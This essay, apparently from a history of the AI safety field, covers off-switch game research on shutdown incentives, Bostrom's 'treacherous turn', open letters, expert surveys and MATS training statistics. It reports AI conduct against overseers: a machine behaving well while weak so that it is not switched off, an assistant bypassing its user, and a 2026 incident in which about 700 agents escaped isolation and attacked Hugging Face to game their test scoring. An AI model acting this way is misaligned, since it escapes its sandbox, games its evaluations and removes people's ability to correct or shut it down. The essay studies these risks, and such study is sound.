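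The robot also has to consider its owner's true preferences possible. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that a programmer's error in the machine's model of what people value can remove its reason to obey a shutdown command. If the household robot were wrongly certain that the papers didn't matter, it would learn nothing from the owner's attempt to stop it. Carey wanted researchers to look for systems that would accept shutdown as long as one small, verified component worked, even if the rest of the model was wrong.

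Other researchers reworked the mathematics in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025). Both papers support the original conclusion that a robot dealing with a fallible human will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

Russell's group later found a harder problem by dropping the original game's assumption that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI assistant has a program meant to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the program was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the program is worth 0.

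| User's system | Payoff from running old-style program | Payoff from running new-style program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the program loses 1 on average, and to agree on version 2.0, where it gains 2. The average payoff is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old-style programs without asking and asks only about new-style ones, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The best assistant therefore bypasses the user half the time, even though the user is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

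If the AI could tell the human everything it had seen, it could always defer without losing anything. But Garber and colleagues also found cases where letting the AI send a limited message, or giving the human more information, made the AI defer less. The original result is therefore weakest when an AI knows far more than people do and can't explain all of it, which is when people would most want to rely on the result. Companies also train most of today's models with RLHF, which doesn't give a model this kind of explicit uncertainty about what people want.

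### Alignment in ordinary computer science departments

The National Science Foundation, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute helped fund the first off-switch paper, and the National Science Foundation also funded Dylan Hadfield-Menell's graduate fellowship. Some alignment research could therefore get ordinary science funding even in 2016. Hadfield-Menell later started his own group at MIT. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the advisers who had evaluated MIRI's work for Open Philanthropy, became a professor at Berkeley. Students can now write a thesis on alignment with supervisors like these, without joining an institute dedicated to humanity's future.

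Donors have made this easier by supporting individual students. The Future of Life Institute offers doctoral fellowships, named after Ethereum co-creator Vitalik Buterin, that cover tuition and living costs for students working on existential risks from AI. Fellows must still win a university place and satisfy a supervisor, so the donor doesn't have to build a new centre or negotiate with a faculty over permanent posts.

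In 2009 an AAAI panel of leading researchers was sceptical about loss of control, but AAAI held a special track for alignment papers at its 2025 and 2026 conferences. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which Russell helped to found, held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. These venues matter to young academics, who need publications that hiring committees will recognise.

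### Why much of the work left

Even so, much alignment research has moved to companies and nonprofits. The off-switch game required little more than algebra and small simulations, but experiments on large models need a lot of computing power. In 2017 OpenAI's spending on cloud computing was about four times the most Russell had expected his whole centre to need in its first year.

Institute researchers also have less access to the newest models than company researchers do, and a larger grant may not change that. A company's researchers can look inside its newest model, change how it is trained and run experiments before its release. Outsiders can usually only send questions to such a model and read its answers. They can look inside models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but these are often less capable than the best private models.

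Universities also find it hard to match companies' pay. FHI had to pay its recruits on Oxford's salary scale even when its donors were generous, and some of its administrators could have earned far more in business. Companies can offer shares as well as higher salaries. Leike went on to lead alignment research at OpenAI and then joined Anthropic. Some academics worked for a university and a company at the same time. Pieter Abbeel, who co-wrote the first off-switch paper, listed both OpenAI and Berkeley as his employers.

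Nonprofits rarely pay as well as the companies, but they can act quickly. They can hire a programmer without a doctorate, or accept a grant without a philosophy faculty's approval. Doctoral students may need five years to finish a thesis, and by then the models they started with are long out of date. Theoretical work such as the off-switch game depends less on any particular model, and much of it has stayed in universities.

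## Endorsements by famous people, and open letters

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book from FHI, reached far more people than the institute's papers did. Oxford University Press published it in the summer of 2014, and it soon appeared on a New York Times bestseller list. By the end of January 2015, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had all publicly warned about advanced AI.

### *Superintelligence* and its famous readers

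Bostrom argued that a machine's intelligence and its goals can vary independently, so a very capable machine could have almost any goal. He also described a "treacherous turn", in which a machine with bad goals behaves well while it is weak, because its makers would otherwise correct it or switch it off, and stops once it is strong enough that they can't. A long record of good behaviour therefore can't prove that a machine is safe, which is a problem because engineers normally rely on testing. In the book's preface, he wrote that many of its points were probably wrong.

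His readers were less guarded. Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he told an audience at MIT that developing AI was like "summoning the demon" and that he favoured some regulatory oversight. Gates was milder when he answered questions on Reddit in January 2015. He expected machines to take over many jobs first, which could be a good thing. A few decades later, he thought, they would be intelligent enough to worry about. He said he agreed with Musk and didn't understand why some people were unconcerned.

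In May 2014, before the book came out, Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek wrote in the *Independent* that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might also be the last. In December Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He said a machine could redesign itself ever faster, while people were limited by slow biological evolution. I. J. Good had made much the same argument in 1965.

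### What people signed

Over the next twelve years, people who signed open letters about AI agreed to very different things.

| Date | Text | What the signatories supported | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Puerto Rico letter | More research on making AI safe and beneficial | Over 8,000 |
| January 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | 23 principles for research, ethics and long-term risks | Several thousand AI researchers |
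| March 2023 | Pause letter | At least six months without training anything more powerful than GPT-4 | Over 30,000 |
| May 2023 | Extinction statement | Making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Over 350 at launch |
| October 2025 | Statement on superintelligence | A prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Over 700 at launch, later over 50,000 |
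| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" | US support for developing ways to slow AI down | 1,324 within days |
| October 2026 | Scientists' letter | A body to set containment standards and record serious incidents | 400 |

The Puerto Rico letter was the mildest. The Future of Life Institute had invited AI researchers from universities and companies to a conference there, and the letter's main demand was that AI systems "must do what we want them to do", which people could support without believing in superintelligence. Hawking and Musk signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three pioneers of deep learning who would later disagree about the danger of AI. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, calls the conference a landmark for work on safe AI. Another open letter, in July 2015, was about weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. About 4,500 AI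 and robotics researchers had signed it by the time Belfield wrote.

At the institute's Asilomar conference in 2017, the organisers kept a principle only if at least 90 percent of the participants supported it. This encouraged cautious wording. One principle is to avoid strong assumptions about how capable AI can become, because there is no consensus. Another is that catastrophic risks deserve planning in proportion to their expected impact, which a person could accept while thinking that impact was close to zero.

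In the pause letter of March 2023, signatories including Bengio, Russell and Musk called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. No leading company stopped, and Musk had incorporated an AI company, xAI, that month. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

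Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei signed it. They could do so and keep training larger models because it proposed no policy. Following the pause letter would have required much more of the companies, but someone could support it out of concern about disinformation or jobs, without expecting AI to kill anyone.

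### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

Hinton had not signed the pause letter, but he signed the extinction statement. On 1 May 2023 the *New York Times* reported that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. He had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more, but no longer believed it. One of his reasons was that many copies of a digital model can learn different things at the same time and share them by combining their changes, whereas people can pass on knowledge only slowly, through words. He came to suspect that this made digital intelligence better than human intelligence.

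Bengio signed both texts. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but after ChatGPT he thought it might take only a few years to a couple of decades. He later wrote that he found it hard to accept that his life's work might do great harm, and that researchers have psychological reasons to avoid thinking about that possibility.

Both men attributed the change mainly to what language models could now do. They had for years been in contact with people worried about AI, and had signed the 2015 open letter, so the arguments were not new to them.

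### Superintelligence and the employees' letter

The statement of 22 October 2025 went further than any earlier letter with comparable backing. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories on the first day, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later put the number above 50,000. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

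Signatories interpreted the statement differently. One, writing in Asia Times, described it as a call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in 2023. Russell described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures, according to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The disagreement is about how soon scientists could meet the statement's conditions, because the statement amounts to a permanent ban for anyone who thinks they never will.

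Employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July 2026. It says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The employees warned that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to set the pace deliberately. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, soon found 1,324 signatures on the site.

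Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the workers weren't asking anyone to slow down yet. The headline of ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) would have given some readers a different impression.

The restraint was probably deliberate. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the organisers had made the letter about as explicit as they could without losing important signatures. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that they were "softpedaling". He wrote that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20 percent or a 90 percent chance of destroying civilisation, and that somebody would close a bridge if engineers had that argument about it. Mowshowitz accepted that the wording was deliberately vague but still thought the compromise was right.

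He also reproduced Andrew Trask's count of the share of staff who had signed by the first evening, which was 9.8 percent at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind. These figures are rough, and the staff numbers, taken from LinkedIn, include many people who do no research. An employee who didn't sign may have disagreed with the letter or not seen it. The list is good evidence that many senior researchers were worried, but not of what most of their colleagues thought.

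### How an endorsement can change things

An endorsement can make it easier for the next person to speak. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies complained that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns, and six of them withheld their names, according to The Hill. Two years later, almost a quarter of the first-day signatures on the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* were anonymous, even though OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list that day and counted 267 anonymous signatures out of 1,134.

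A worried employee may assume that nobody else is worried. A public list of signatories shows that others are, and lets each signatory know that the rest have learned this too. John Schulman, chief scientist of the company Thinking Machines, gave this "common knowledge" as his reason for signing. Employees of Google and OpenAI used the same reasoning in a letter about military AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that they thought officials could play the companies off against each other only while staff didn't know where their counterparts stood.

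In September 2026, one public warning was quickly followed by others. Jacob Coxon, a researcher little known to the public, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, soon wrote "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance above 10 percent within a decade, according to *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Paul Christiano then warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Hubinger was plainly answering Coxon, since he repeated Coxon's words. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only two months earlier, and some of these people might have spoken out even if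 Coxon had not.

Endorsements can also persuade donors. The clearest case is Karnofsky, who wrote that the reception of *Superintelligence* helped change his mind about a message he had long heard from MIRI. Musk gave $10 million just after the Puerto Rico conference, but he had already been warning about AI for months, so the conference may have determined only when and where he gave.

Politicians also drew on these endorsements. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement to the European Parliament in September 2023. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted it the following month in the speech in which he announced the UK AI Safety Institute. Bengio and Russell testified to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, and Bengio later chaired an international scientific report on AI safety for governments. In late 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders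 cited Hinton in a call for action, which Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent.

This doesn't prove that the statement changed policy. Britain had announced its AI taskforce in April 2023, a month before the statement, and ChatGPT had already made AI a political issue. Sunak might have built his institute anyway and quoted something else. Belfield, drawing on research about how groups of experts influence governments, expects them to have the most effect when an issue is new and uncertain and the experts agree. In 2023 the issue was new to most politicians, but the experts were divided.

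An open letter's effect is easier to see when its signatories can withhold something. Belfield describes how 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, in April 2018 because of its links with an arms company, and KAIST soon promised not to work on autonomous weapons. That month about 3,000 Google employees objected to a Pentagon contract, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract. The people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" could have put similar pressure on their employers, but they addressed the government.

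Anthropic later postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, as 24.kg's *OpenAI и Anthropic предложили притормозить гонку за сверхинтеллектом* reports. The letter may have contributed to the delay, as may the security incidents of that summer. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, thinks the companies exaggerate how much they depend on one another and could stop unilaterally, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

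### What other AI researchers think

The signatures on an open letter show only who agrees with it. The best-known attempt to learn what AI researchers in general think is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group led by Katja Grace. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, for which the group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues. The group received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 percent.

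One question asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Of the 1,321 people who answered this version, half gave 5 percent or less, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5 percent among the audience at a Harvard event. The organisers had slightly reworded the question and asked people to choose from ranges, which may explain part of the gap, but people who attend a talk on AI risk are also a poor sample of AI researchers.

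The latest edition dates from December 2024, although AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses, heard back from 10 percent and analysed 1,580 responses. The median answer to the same question had doubled to 10 percent.

Opinion had probably changed less than that. People tend to answer in round numbers, and across the question's three versions, 51 percent of respondents gave a figure of 10 percent or more, so the median only just reached 10. The mean rose by about two points, to 18.3 percent. The answers also predate 2025 and leave out many researchers at leading companies, which now publish less.

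Critics object that with a response rate of 10 or 15 percent, the results could be heavily biased, since people who already worry about AI may be more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers that the invitation did not mention risk and that the group paid people to take part. In 2023 about 95 percent of people who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit because of the questions on extinction. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent.

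This makes it unlikely that committed activists produced the result, though it can't show what the majority who didn't reply would have answered. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests the sample may be biased the opposite way, towards researchers who are optimistic about their field. It is safer to rely on the number of concerned researchers than on percentages. Roughly 760 people in the 2024 sample put the risk at 10 percent or more, so even if everyone who didn't reply thought the danger was zero, concern would extend well beyond a few eccentrics.

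The exact probabilities deserve much less trust. In 2024 the respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they gave the full automation of every occupation a 50% chance only by 2098. The two events are nearly the same, yet the wording moved the date by 56 years, so the respondents probably don't have precise views on extinction either.

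Other surveys seem more reassuring or more alarming partly because of their questions. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni polled fellows of the AAAI. Of the 80 who responded, 67.5 percent expected superintelligence to be more than 25 years away and 25 percent thought it would never come. He took this as evidence that experts did not see a threat. Russell and Allan Dafoe replied that he had asked when superintelligence would arrive, and that people could expect it in thirty years and still be worried.

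The publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, and almost 40 percent wanted to slow the most advanced AI, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity. With so few respondents, chance alone could shift these figures by almost ten percentage points in either direction.

### Ng, LeCun and the AI ethics researchers

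In 2015 Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning project and took part in the AAAI panel of 2008–09, compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answered that people were behaving as if they planned to move to Mars without considering what they would breathe there. Who is right depends on how soon the problem will arise and how long it will take to solve, and the analogies don't help much with either question.

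By 2023 Ng was making a more political objection, that large companies were encouraging fears of extinction to get regulations that would hurt open-source competitors. Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could talk about the danger. That is a good defense of his own motives, but it doesn't address those of the executives who signed with him. They may have been sincere and still have preferred rules that suited them.

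LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence and that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. Omohundro's old argument addresses the second point, because a machine without that desire could still seek power as a means to another goal. When Hinton, Bengio and other scientists from 34 countries called for a new oversight body in October 2026, LeCun declined to join them. Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026) reports that he attributed the recent security incidents mostly to engineering errors.

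He has a point about Hugging Face, since better isolation would have kept OpenAI's agents away from it. But poor isolation explains only how the agents got out. About 700 of them joined an attack that nobody had asked for, mainly to learn how the test scored them and game it. That looks more like the boat in the lagoon than a leaking pipe. LeCun and the other two still disagree about whether this kind of fault leads to catastrophe or remains something engineers can repair.

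AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as discrimination and the exploitation of workers, disputed the emphasis on powerful future AI. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell said the pause letter spread hype about imaginary powerful minds and ignored what companies were already doing to people. The letter had cited one of their papers in support. They wanted regulation that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for the results.

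Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi later tested one form of this worry in experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. Reading about catastrophic risks did not make participants less concerned about present harms. The result is reassuring about public opinion, but it doesn't settle whether funders and ministers, who have limited money and time, neglect one problem when they take up the other.

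### What a famous name is evidence of

An endorsement is evidence of danger only if the person was more likely to give it if the danger was real. Suppose a reader in 2015 thought the worry had a 10 percent chance of being justified, and that Hawking was twice as likely to issue his warning if it was justified as if it wasn't. His warning should then raise the reader's estimate to about 18 percent. If Musk and Gates had reached the same view independently and were equally good judges, the three warnings together should raise it to about 47 percent.

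Musk, Gates and Hawking had not reached the argument independently. Musk was recommending Bostrom's book, Gates said he agreed with Musk, and Hawking wrote his article with Russell and Tegmark. Bostrom had drawn on Yudkowsky. Their three endorsements were therefore little more evidence than one, and a reader who had already studied the argument would learn even less from them.

Hawking's support showed that a very clever outsider could find the case for AI risk convincing. This mattered in 2014, when many people assumed the risk was science fiction, but Hawking had no special knowledge of how learning systems behave or how fast they would improve. Musk and Gates knew more about technology as a business. Musk's gift cost him money, which suggested he was sincere but was not evidence that he was right. He later helped found two companies that build the technology he had called a demon.

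Researchers inside the companies have better information and can use models the public hasn't seen. But their salaries and shares depend on people believing those models are powerful. SMARTmania reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind has invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Financial interest is a weaker objection to Coxon, who resigned before he gave his warning.

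Hinton and Bengio had less to gain from changing their minds, and few people understand neural networks better. But few understand them better than LeCun either, and the three men, who invented much of deep learning, disagree about what it will do.

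## Independent organisations and training programmes, and how fast they grew

In 2025 Stephen McAleese, who had previously tried to count the people working on AI safety, published a list of 69 groups doing technical research, 53 of which had started in 2021 or later. Some of these are university groups or company teams, but most are small independent organisations. More than half of the groups on the list had five staff or fewer.

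### Why nonprofits multiplied after 2020

By 2020 it looked likely that powerful AI would come from large neural networks, and language models had become good enough to experiment on. A few people with a modest computing budget could send questions to a company's model, or study the internals of a smaller one, without a university faculty's permission. They could also get funding, since Open Philanthropy's grants for technical safety peaked in 2021. After ChatGPT's release, officials and journalists wanted to hear from people who understood the models but did not sell them.

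METR tests AI models from outside the companies that build them. Beth Barnes started it in 2022 as ARC Evals, a project within Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, her team tested whether the model could copy itself to new computers and get money to keep running, and concluded that it could not. The project became a separate nonprofit later that year.

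METR's best-known measurement is the "time horizon", an estimate of the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, which take them from seconds to many hours, and gives the model the same tasks. A model with a one-hour horizon can do about half the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though it may need only minutes for them. METR has no model of its own to protect, but it needs a company's permission to test one before release, so the companies still control much of what it sees.

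The Center for AI Safety, which the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks co-founded in 2022, combines research with advocacy. It organised the one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI and has given outside researchers free use of a computing cluster. Its lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to test their largest models and be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A university centre would have had trouble running such a lobbying campaign. McAleese counts only ten staff at the organisation, five in research and five in advocacy.

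MATS, which began in the winter of 2021–22, trains people to work elsewhere in the field. MATS now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, but the programme used to call its participants "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars".

### From application to job at MATS

For the summer 2026 programme, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these numbers:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
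|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36% |
| Went on to a test, interview or similar step | 519 | 24% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or team | 189 | 9% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 6% |

The first application form takes an hour or two, according to MATS. A language model screens out applicants who clearly fall below a minimum standard, and language models then score the rest against fixed criteria. For experimental research, the largest track, half the score is for research skill, 35 percent for technical ability and 15 percent for soft skills. Research skill counts in full if the applicant's experience closely matches the work on offer, but MATS multiplies it by 0.85 for a looser match and by 0.6 for a distant one. An applicant with 8 out of 10 in every category therefore scores 8 with closely matching experience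 and 6.4 with distant experience. Mentors choose among the applicants who remain.

MATS used to be much easier to get into. Its co-director, Ryan Kidd, wrote in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that it accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 percent in summer 2025. The 2025 figure includes people who dropped out partway. Excluding them, the rate was about 7 percent, which is probably the fairer comparison with the 5.7 percent of summer 2026.

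According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, completed applications for the summer programmes rose from 1,184 in 2024 to 1,454 in 2025 and 2,210 in 2026. That is about 37 percent growth a year. (The 2026 figure is slightly higher than the one in the table because seven people had two applications on file.) Some applicants were not new to the field. In MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the 2026 applicants reported having applied before.

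MATS fellows spend 12 weeks on a research project with a mentor, in Berkeley, London or remotely. In summer 2026 MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, plus housing, meals, travel and a research manager. For the 120 fellows it planned to take, the stipends and computing alone would total $3.24 million. Open Philanthropy recommended $2.3 million for the research projects of the winter 2024–25 cohort. The stipend may not need to be so high, since 30 percent of the alumni in an early survey said they would have taken part without one.

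Fellows who do well can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funded research, and MATS has recently accepted about 80 percent of applicants. In autumn 2026 MATS moved to three cohorts a year, as it had announced that spring.

In the early survey, which MATS ran in 2024, 72 people responded, or 46 percent of the alumni of its first four programmes. Of these, 49 percent had a job or internship in alignment or in AI control, which develops safeguards that should work even if a model is misaligned. Another 29 percent were doing alignment research independently, which can be insecure. One person found living on short-term grants too stressful. Only one respondent was working on capabilities research. MATS had first reported 7 percent, but corrected the figure after finding that it had counted people outside the survey's scope.

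MATS now has 527 alumni. It reports that 80 percent of those who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security, and that 10 percent have co-founded an AI safety start-up.

### What the employment figures cannot show

MATS chose these people because they looked likely to succeed, and most had wanted to work on AI safety before they applied. Many would have entered the field without it. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, was handed *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015, and had studied machine learning to prepare for safety work. At MATS he developed the research plan for Apollo Research, the organisation he now runs, which tests models for deception, and met its first staff. He told Asya Bergal, the Coefficient Giving grant-maker who wrote *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026), that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". MATS probably deserves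 some credit for Apollo, but much less for Hobbhahn working on AI safety.

The 2024 survey is also missing answers from more than half of the early alumni. If none of them was working on alignment, the true share was 36 percent instead of 78. It was surely higher than 36 percent, but people with good news are more likely to reply. The survey's wording was also generous. MATS reports that 78 percent thought a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, a figure that includes people who thought this was only possible.

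Alumni can also take jobs that other people would have done nearly as well. In a 2025 survey, MATS asked alumni what had helped them. Thirty-two mentioned greater skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. If the number of jobs is fixed, a better CV mostly changes who gets them, while greater skill can improve the work. MATS treats the results as an upper bound on its effect because respondents were mostly engaged and successful.

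To do better, MATS would have to find out what happened to similar people who did not attend. The 63 applicants on its summer 2026 waiting list are the obvious candidates. Mentors had ranked them too, and the last people admitted were probably much like the first on the list, because selection is noisy. MATS (2026) found that the information in applications explained between 8 and 34 percent of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on a coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to the ratings. (The test may still be useful for screening, because mentors rate only the people MATS admits, and most of them had done well on it.)

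A comparison with the waiting list would still be rough. If people in both groups were about 70 percent likely to work in AI safety later, chance could easily produce a gap of up to 14 percentage points. Some people on the list will also join another programme, so the comparison would partly be between MATS and its competitors. An average may also miss the most important cases, since MATS thought it plausible that one to five fellows accounted for most of the summer 2023 cohort's impact.

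Even the trend in fellows' quality is disputed. In 2025 a commenter who is evidently Oliver Habryka of Lightcone told Kidd that the typical fellow had obviously become worse, and that half of them couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Kidd answered that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores had all consistently risen. He thought the claim about half the fellows was false, though he expected that fellows now spend more time on experiments and less on strategy. MATS's later analysis doesn't settle the argument, because mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 for four cohorts in a row, and mentors may have come to expect more.

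### Too many researchers, too few managers

Several people who train researchers think the field now produces too many of them compared with managers, founders and policy staff. The forum user guneyulasturker, who wanted to build a similar field around the welfare of AI systems, cited a training system "over-optimized for researchers" as one mistake to avoid.

By one count from spring 2026, more than 20 research fellowships expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, while about seven programmes for other kinds of work expected to train around 300. Employers told the people who made the count that a research vacancy drew dozens of qualified applicants. An advertisement for other work might draw hundreds of applications, but often no more than five from people who met the basic requirements. This evidence is anecdotal, and the people who collected it were opening a residency for the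 candidates they thought were missing. They also set a demanding standard, since they wanted programme managers who already understood AI safety well.

The kind of staff an organisation most needs varies with its size. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024) divides the people employers wanted into "iterators", who run experiments on an existing research plan, "connectors", who come up with new plans, and "amplifiers", who manage people and projects. Organisations with fewer than ten staff wanted iterators most, as did safety teams at the big AI companies. Only growing organisations, with 10 to 30 staff, wanted amplifiers most. This makes sense, because at about that size the founders can no longer supervise everyone.

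In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders and found that organisations had plenty of promising junior applicants but too few senior researchers to supervise them. They therefore hired mainly people who needed little help. Another thousand graduates would not fix the shortage of supervisors. The best evidence a candidate could offer was having worked with someone the employer trusted, which helps explain why fellowships lead to jobs. Employers expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, as AI systems took over more of it.

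Policy staff lack something else. Many technically strong candidates did not know how Congress differs from a government agency, or how either makes decisions, and Teichman's interviewees thought people learned this mostly by working in government. He spoke to fewer people in policy than in technical research, so this finding is less secure. MATS itself was harder to enter through policy. In summer 2026 it made offers to 17 of the 445 people who had chosen the policy and strategy track, or 3.8 percent, compared with 6.4 percent on the experimental track. (People could choose more than one.)

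Kidd blames status, because he thinks the movements behind AI safety admire the lone researcher more than the person who builds an organisation. He also thinks funders have sometimes held back young organisations that wanted to grow. He acknowledges a conflict of interest, since he runs an organisation himself. Bergal argues that someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety has roughly doubled their own contribution. She thinks many recent recruits at places such as METR and Apollo would do more good by starting organisations that bring people in. Her team at Coefficient Giving gave more than $150 million for such work in 2025.

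The doubling argument can't apply to everybody, because somebody has to do the research. It also assumes that the friend works on something useful, which Habryka thought was often untrue. A business that makes something useless eventually runs out of customers, but an AI safety nonprofit can carry on as long as donors like it. Its leaders therefore need to understand the research well enough to notice when it is going wrong, and he considered the lack of strong researchers on MATS's staff its biggest problem. He also warned that a field which attracts crowds and then rejects most of them gives the people it rejects a reason to game its standards. Kidd had felt little such pressure from rejected applicants.

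Their positions are closer than they sound, since Habryka also wants more people to start organisations, provided they have first shown good judgement. In autumn 2026 MATS added a track for founders and people who build up the field.

### How many people work on AI safety?

In 2022, McAleese estimated that AI safety had about 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs), a measure that counts two people who each work half-time on safety as one. In 2025 he estimated 1,100. He found organisations using Google's Gemini Deep Research, visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. His 2025 totals were 645 FTEs at 70 technical organisations, of which about 620 were still active, and 489 at 45 organisations doing policy, advocacy and other work.

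Total staff grew from 400 to 1,100 over three years, a compound growth rate of 40 percent a year ((1,100 / 400)^(1/3) = 1.40).

| Staff | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Other | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

McAleese gives a growth rate of 21 percent for technical staff, based on a curve he fitted to the years 2010 to 2025. His figure is lower than 40 percent mostly because the curve leaves out policy and advocacy, which grew much faster. The curve also includes the slow years before 2020, while the table starts in 2022.

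The way he built the curve probably lowered the growth rate further. His list gives one founding date and one staff number for each organisation, and he seems to have applied the current staff number to every year since the founding. Google DeepMind would then have had 30 safety researchers in 2010. This method gives about 406 technical staff for 2022, although he estimated 300 at the time. The curve therefore mostly measures new organisations and misses the growth of existing ones. However, some of the increase between his two estimates may come from a more thorough search the second time.

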